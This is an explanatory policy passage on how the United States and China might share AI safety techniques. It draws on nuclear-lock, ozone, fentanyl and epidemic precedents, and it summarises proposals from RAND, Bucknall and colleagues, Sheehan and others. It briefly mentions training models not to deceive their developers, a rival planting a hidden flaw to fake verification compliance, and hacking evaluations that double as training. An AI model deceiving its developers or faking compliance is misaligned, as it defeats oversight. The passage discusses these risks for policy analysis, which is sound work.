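Both governments also fear what criminals and terrorists could do with AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release it publicly. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) expected Chinese models to become about as capable and dangerous before long. After the Beijing summit that May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

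### Sharing safety techniques with a rival

Governments that want to make each other's systems safer have to do it without giving away secrets. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined this problem in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of American help with nuclear safety. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of its warhead locks with the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. A more complex technique is harder to share, because engineers have to work together for some time and see more of each other's systems. Ding argues that this kind of help depends on trust between the two sides' experts.

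The argument applies unevenly to AI. An official can quickly explain why a person should approve certain actions before an AI system takes them. Training a model not to deceive its developers is much more like the complex case, because nobody could teach the method properly without discussing how the model was trained.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, also treats contact between experts as groundwork for later cooperation. Earlier contacts helped Washington share nuclear weapon locks with Moscow, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Contact between experts can also outlast official contact. NTI (2026) reports that rivalry has derailed the two governments' work on nuclear security, but specialists from both countries still met at the joint training centre near Beijing in July.

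Even trusted experts could make a rival's AI more capable by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate more highly. This can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but RAND points out that it can equally make a model follow Communist Party ideology. Developers can also use a test of a model's hacking skills to train those skills into it. A country that trusts its AI more may also give it riskier jobs, especially in the armed forces. American officials withheld warhead locks from Pakistan because they similarly feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them closer to readiness.

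RAND therefore favours discussing risk-management procedures, danger thresholds and incident reporting. It concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the techniques themselves eventually, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. The United States may have more to learn from China about incident reporting than to teach it, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

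*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four kinds of joint work. It assesses whether each would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | A danger they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | A rival plants a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance |
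| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build harmful systems |
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research and protocols to be less difficult areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be limited to confirming a particular claim, much as the Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights over other countries only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The researchers based these judgments on reasoning, without data on how often such projects leak secrets, and did not ask which area would do the most good. They also describe methods of checking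 the use of computing power as still at an early stage, so governments could start on the research now but could not yet base a treaty on it.

### Proposals for the talks

Most of the proposals in 2026 were modest. Sheehan calls his "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would tell each other about new threats and ways to test for them. Neither would have to believe the other's promises. But Sheehan thinks long conversations show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which could stop each government from assuming the worst. He would share a technique that made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. In practice, nobody can measure either effect so exactly, and officials would have to argue about techniques whose safety and capability gains were much closer.

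MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with three risks, namely cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing its own. They consider two other proposals too ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that limit China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft.

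Knight and Singer would share more technical knowledge than RAND would, but they want the two countries to discuss only how to test models and to keep the results secret. A laboratory might measure whether people can make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance faster with AI than with published papers. Scientists could compare ways of running that experiment safely without sharing the prompts that made the model helpful. This approach seems workable in biology, where the design of an experiment reveals little, but it is riskier for hacking, because the test itself can become training material.

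Knight and Singer also offer a precedent from genetics. In 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies to try to protect them from HIV. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him and brought its written rules, if not necessarily its practice, closer to those of Europe and North America. This shows that China will adopt foreign safety standards, but it gave up little by doing so, since neither its army nor its economy depended on editing babies' genes.

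Sheehan agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the talks should not become a negotiation. He argues that safety takes sustained effort, so a government that offers it half-heartedly in exchange for chips will not do it well. This is a good argument against trading chips for safety, but ruling out every bargain would also rule out the kinds of payments and concessions that helped win China's cooperation on ozone and fentanyl. Exchanging good practice can help a government do what it already wants to do, but is unlikely to persuade it to accept a measure whose drawbacks outweigh its domestic benefits.

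### Which precedent fits which problem

Nuclear security is the best precedent for preventing **misuse by outsiders**. Each government wants to keep its most dangerous models from thieves, and it can take advice on guarding them without handing them over. But not all of the safeguards carry over. Inspectors can tell something is wrong when half a kilogram of uranium is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Companies therefore have to stop the copying or catch it as it happens.

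Open models are closer to fentanyl precursors, which Chinese companies sell for many lawful purposes while much of the harm occurs abroad. Casper's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* argues that the two countries have a converging interest in overseeing the most advanced of these models, and Chinese authorities have themselves warned that open models help misuse spread. But China's AI companies use open models to win users around the world, so if Washington asks for restrictions, Beijing will probably suspect an attempt to hold those companies back and may want something in return.

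**Accidents** are more like epidemics. The company whose model goes wrong will know first, and it may prefer to say nothing, like a provincial official who sees a cluster of pneumonia cases. Its government then has to decide whether to tell a rival. An incident channel would make reporting easier but wouldn't give either government a reason to report. The two governments would also have to agree not to punish honest reports, for instance by banning a company's products as soon as it admits a fault. China's prompt reporting of bird flu in 2013, when openness carried little risk, is the hopeful example. The 2008 financial crisis shows that the officials using the channel also need the authority to act on what they hear.

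**Limits on development** have the weakest support from the precedents. China cut pollution and built new industries by acting alone on climate, while a country that slowed its AI alone would mainly fall behind. This weakens the comparison with climate policy, which otherwise looks like the closest of the seven cases because each country is tempted to let the other hold back. The ozone treaty set binding limits with the help of substitutes, payments, a trade ban and a gas that scientists could measure from abroad. American and Soviet arms control is closer in subject, but it relied on counting missiles, and nobody can yet check a rival's AI training as reliably.
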